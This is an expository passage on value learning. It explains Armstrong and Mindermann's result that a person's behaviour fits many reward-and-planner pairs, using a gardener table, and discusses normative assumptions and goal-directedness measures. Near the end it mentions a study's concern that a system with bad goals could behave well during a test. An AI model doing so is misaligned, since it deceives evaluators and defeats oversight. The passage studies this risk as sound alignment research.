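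### Why behaviour doesn't determine a goal

Better experiments would reduce many of these problems, but one problem would remain even with perfect knowledge of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied machines that try to learn people's goals by watching them. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into a policy. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for a pair that satisfies

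p(R) = π

For every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. For example, all of these pairs fit a gardener who waters her plants exactly when they need it:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Healthy plants for little effort | She chooses the best policy |
| Dead plants and a lot of effort | She chooses the worst policy for getting them |
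| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She takes the most rewarding act at each moment |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment | She takes the least rewarding act at each moment |
| Nothing | She follows the same policy whatever she wants |

Most people would choose the first row because the others look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't reject the others by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do with contrived ones.

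They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a few more lines of code can run its planner on its reward function to get the policy, and a few more can turn the policy into any of the pairs in the last three rows of the table. These degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair. The second row comes from reversing two signs in the first, so it is about as simple.

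They also argue, without proof, that the correct description of a real person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It must state how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are irrational, so a description would include judgements that the behaviour doesn't contain. This argument is weaker for an invented gardener with one simple goal. For her, the description in the first row may be about as short as the others, but simplicity still gives no reason to prefer it.

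The ambiguity matters in practice for a machine that acts on somebody's behalf. Whatever policy the machine follows, its loss is at least half of the greatest possible loss under some reward function, and the person's behaviour alone can't rule that reward function out.

One reply is that simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages, such as one that abbreviates the correct pair to a single character. They restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above need only short programs, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. A language that favoured the correct pair would need built-in information about human goals, so this reply seems to move the missing assumption into the choice of language.

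A second reply is that people infer each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how well they plan. They call these normative assumptions and propose building some into machines. A common one is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often, as in the formula for the darts players' aim. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong for people in general, because human mistakes are systematic.

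Experiments don't remove the ambiguity either. The gardeners in the first and second rows would respond identically to every change in their environment. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, both would stop watering. Under the behavioural definition of Ward and colleagues, both therefore intend to make the plants grow. Under their other definition, which uses the gardener's utilities, the second gardener intends no result, because not watering would already suit her better. Their theorem that the two definitions agree avoids this conflict by making the normative assumption that the agent plans optimally.

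Armstrong and Mindermann's argument uses only behaviour, so evidence from inside the agent might help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends combining behavioural tests with measurements of a model's internal representations, partly because a system with bad goals could behave well during a test. But researchers still have to decide which internal states count as goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. It argues that even after we agree on definitions of "cheese" and "intention", we still have to decide what counts as wanting cheese.

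The intended decision doesn't have this problem, because it is an output of the policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows. If the soil is dry and no rain is coming, all five gardeners in the table are about to water the plants.
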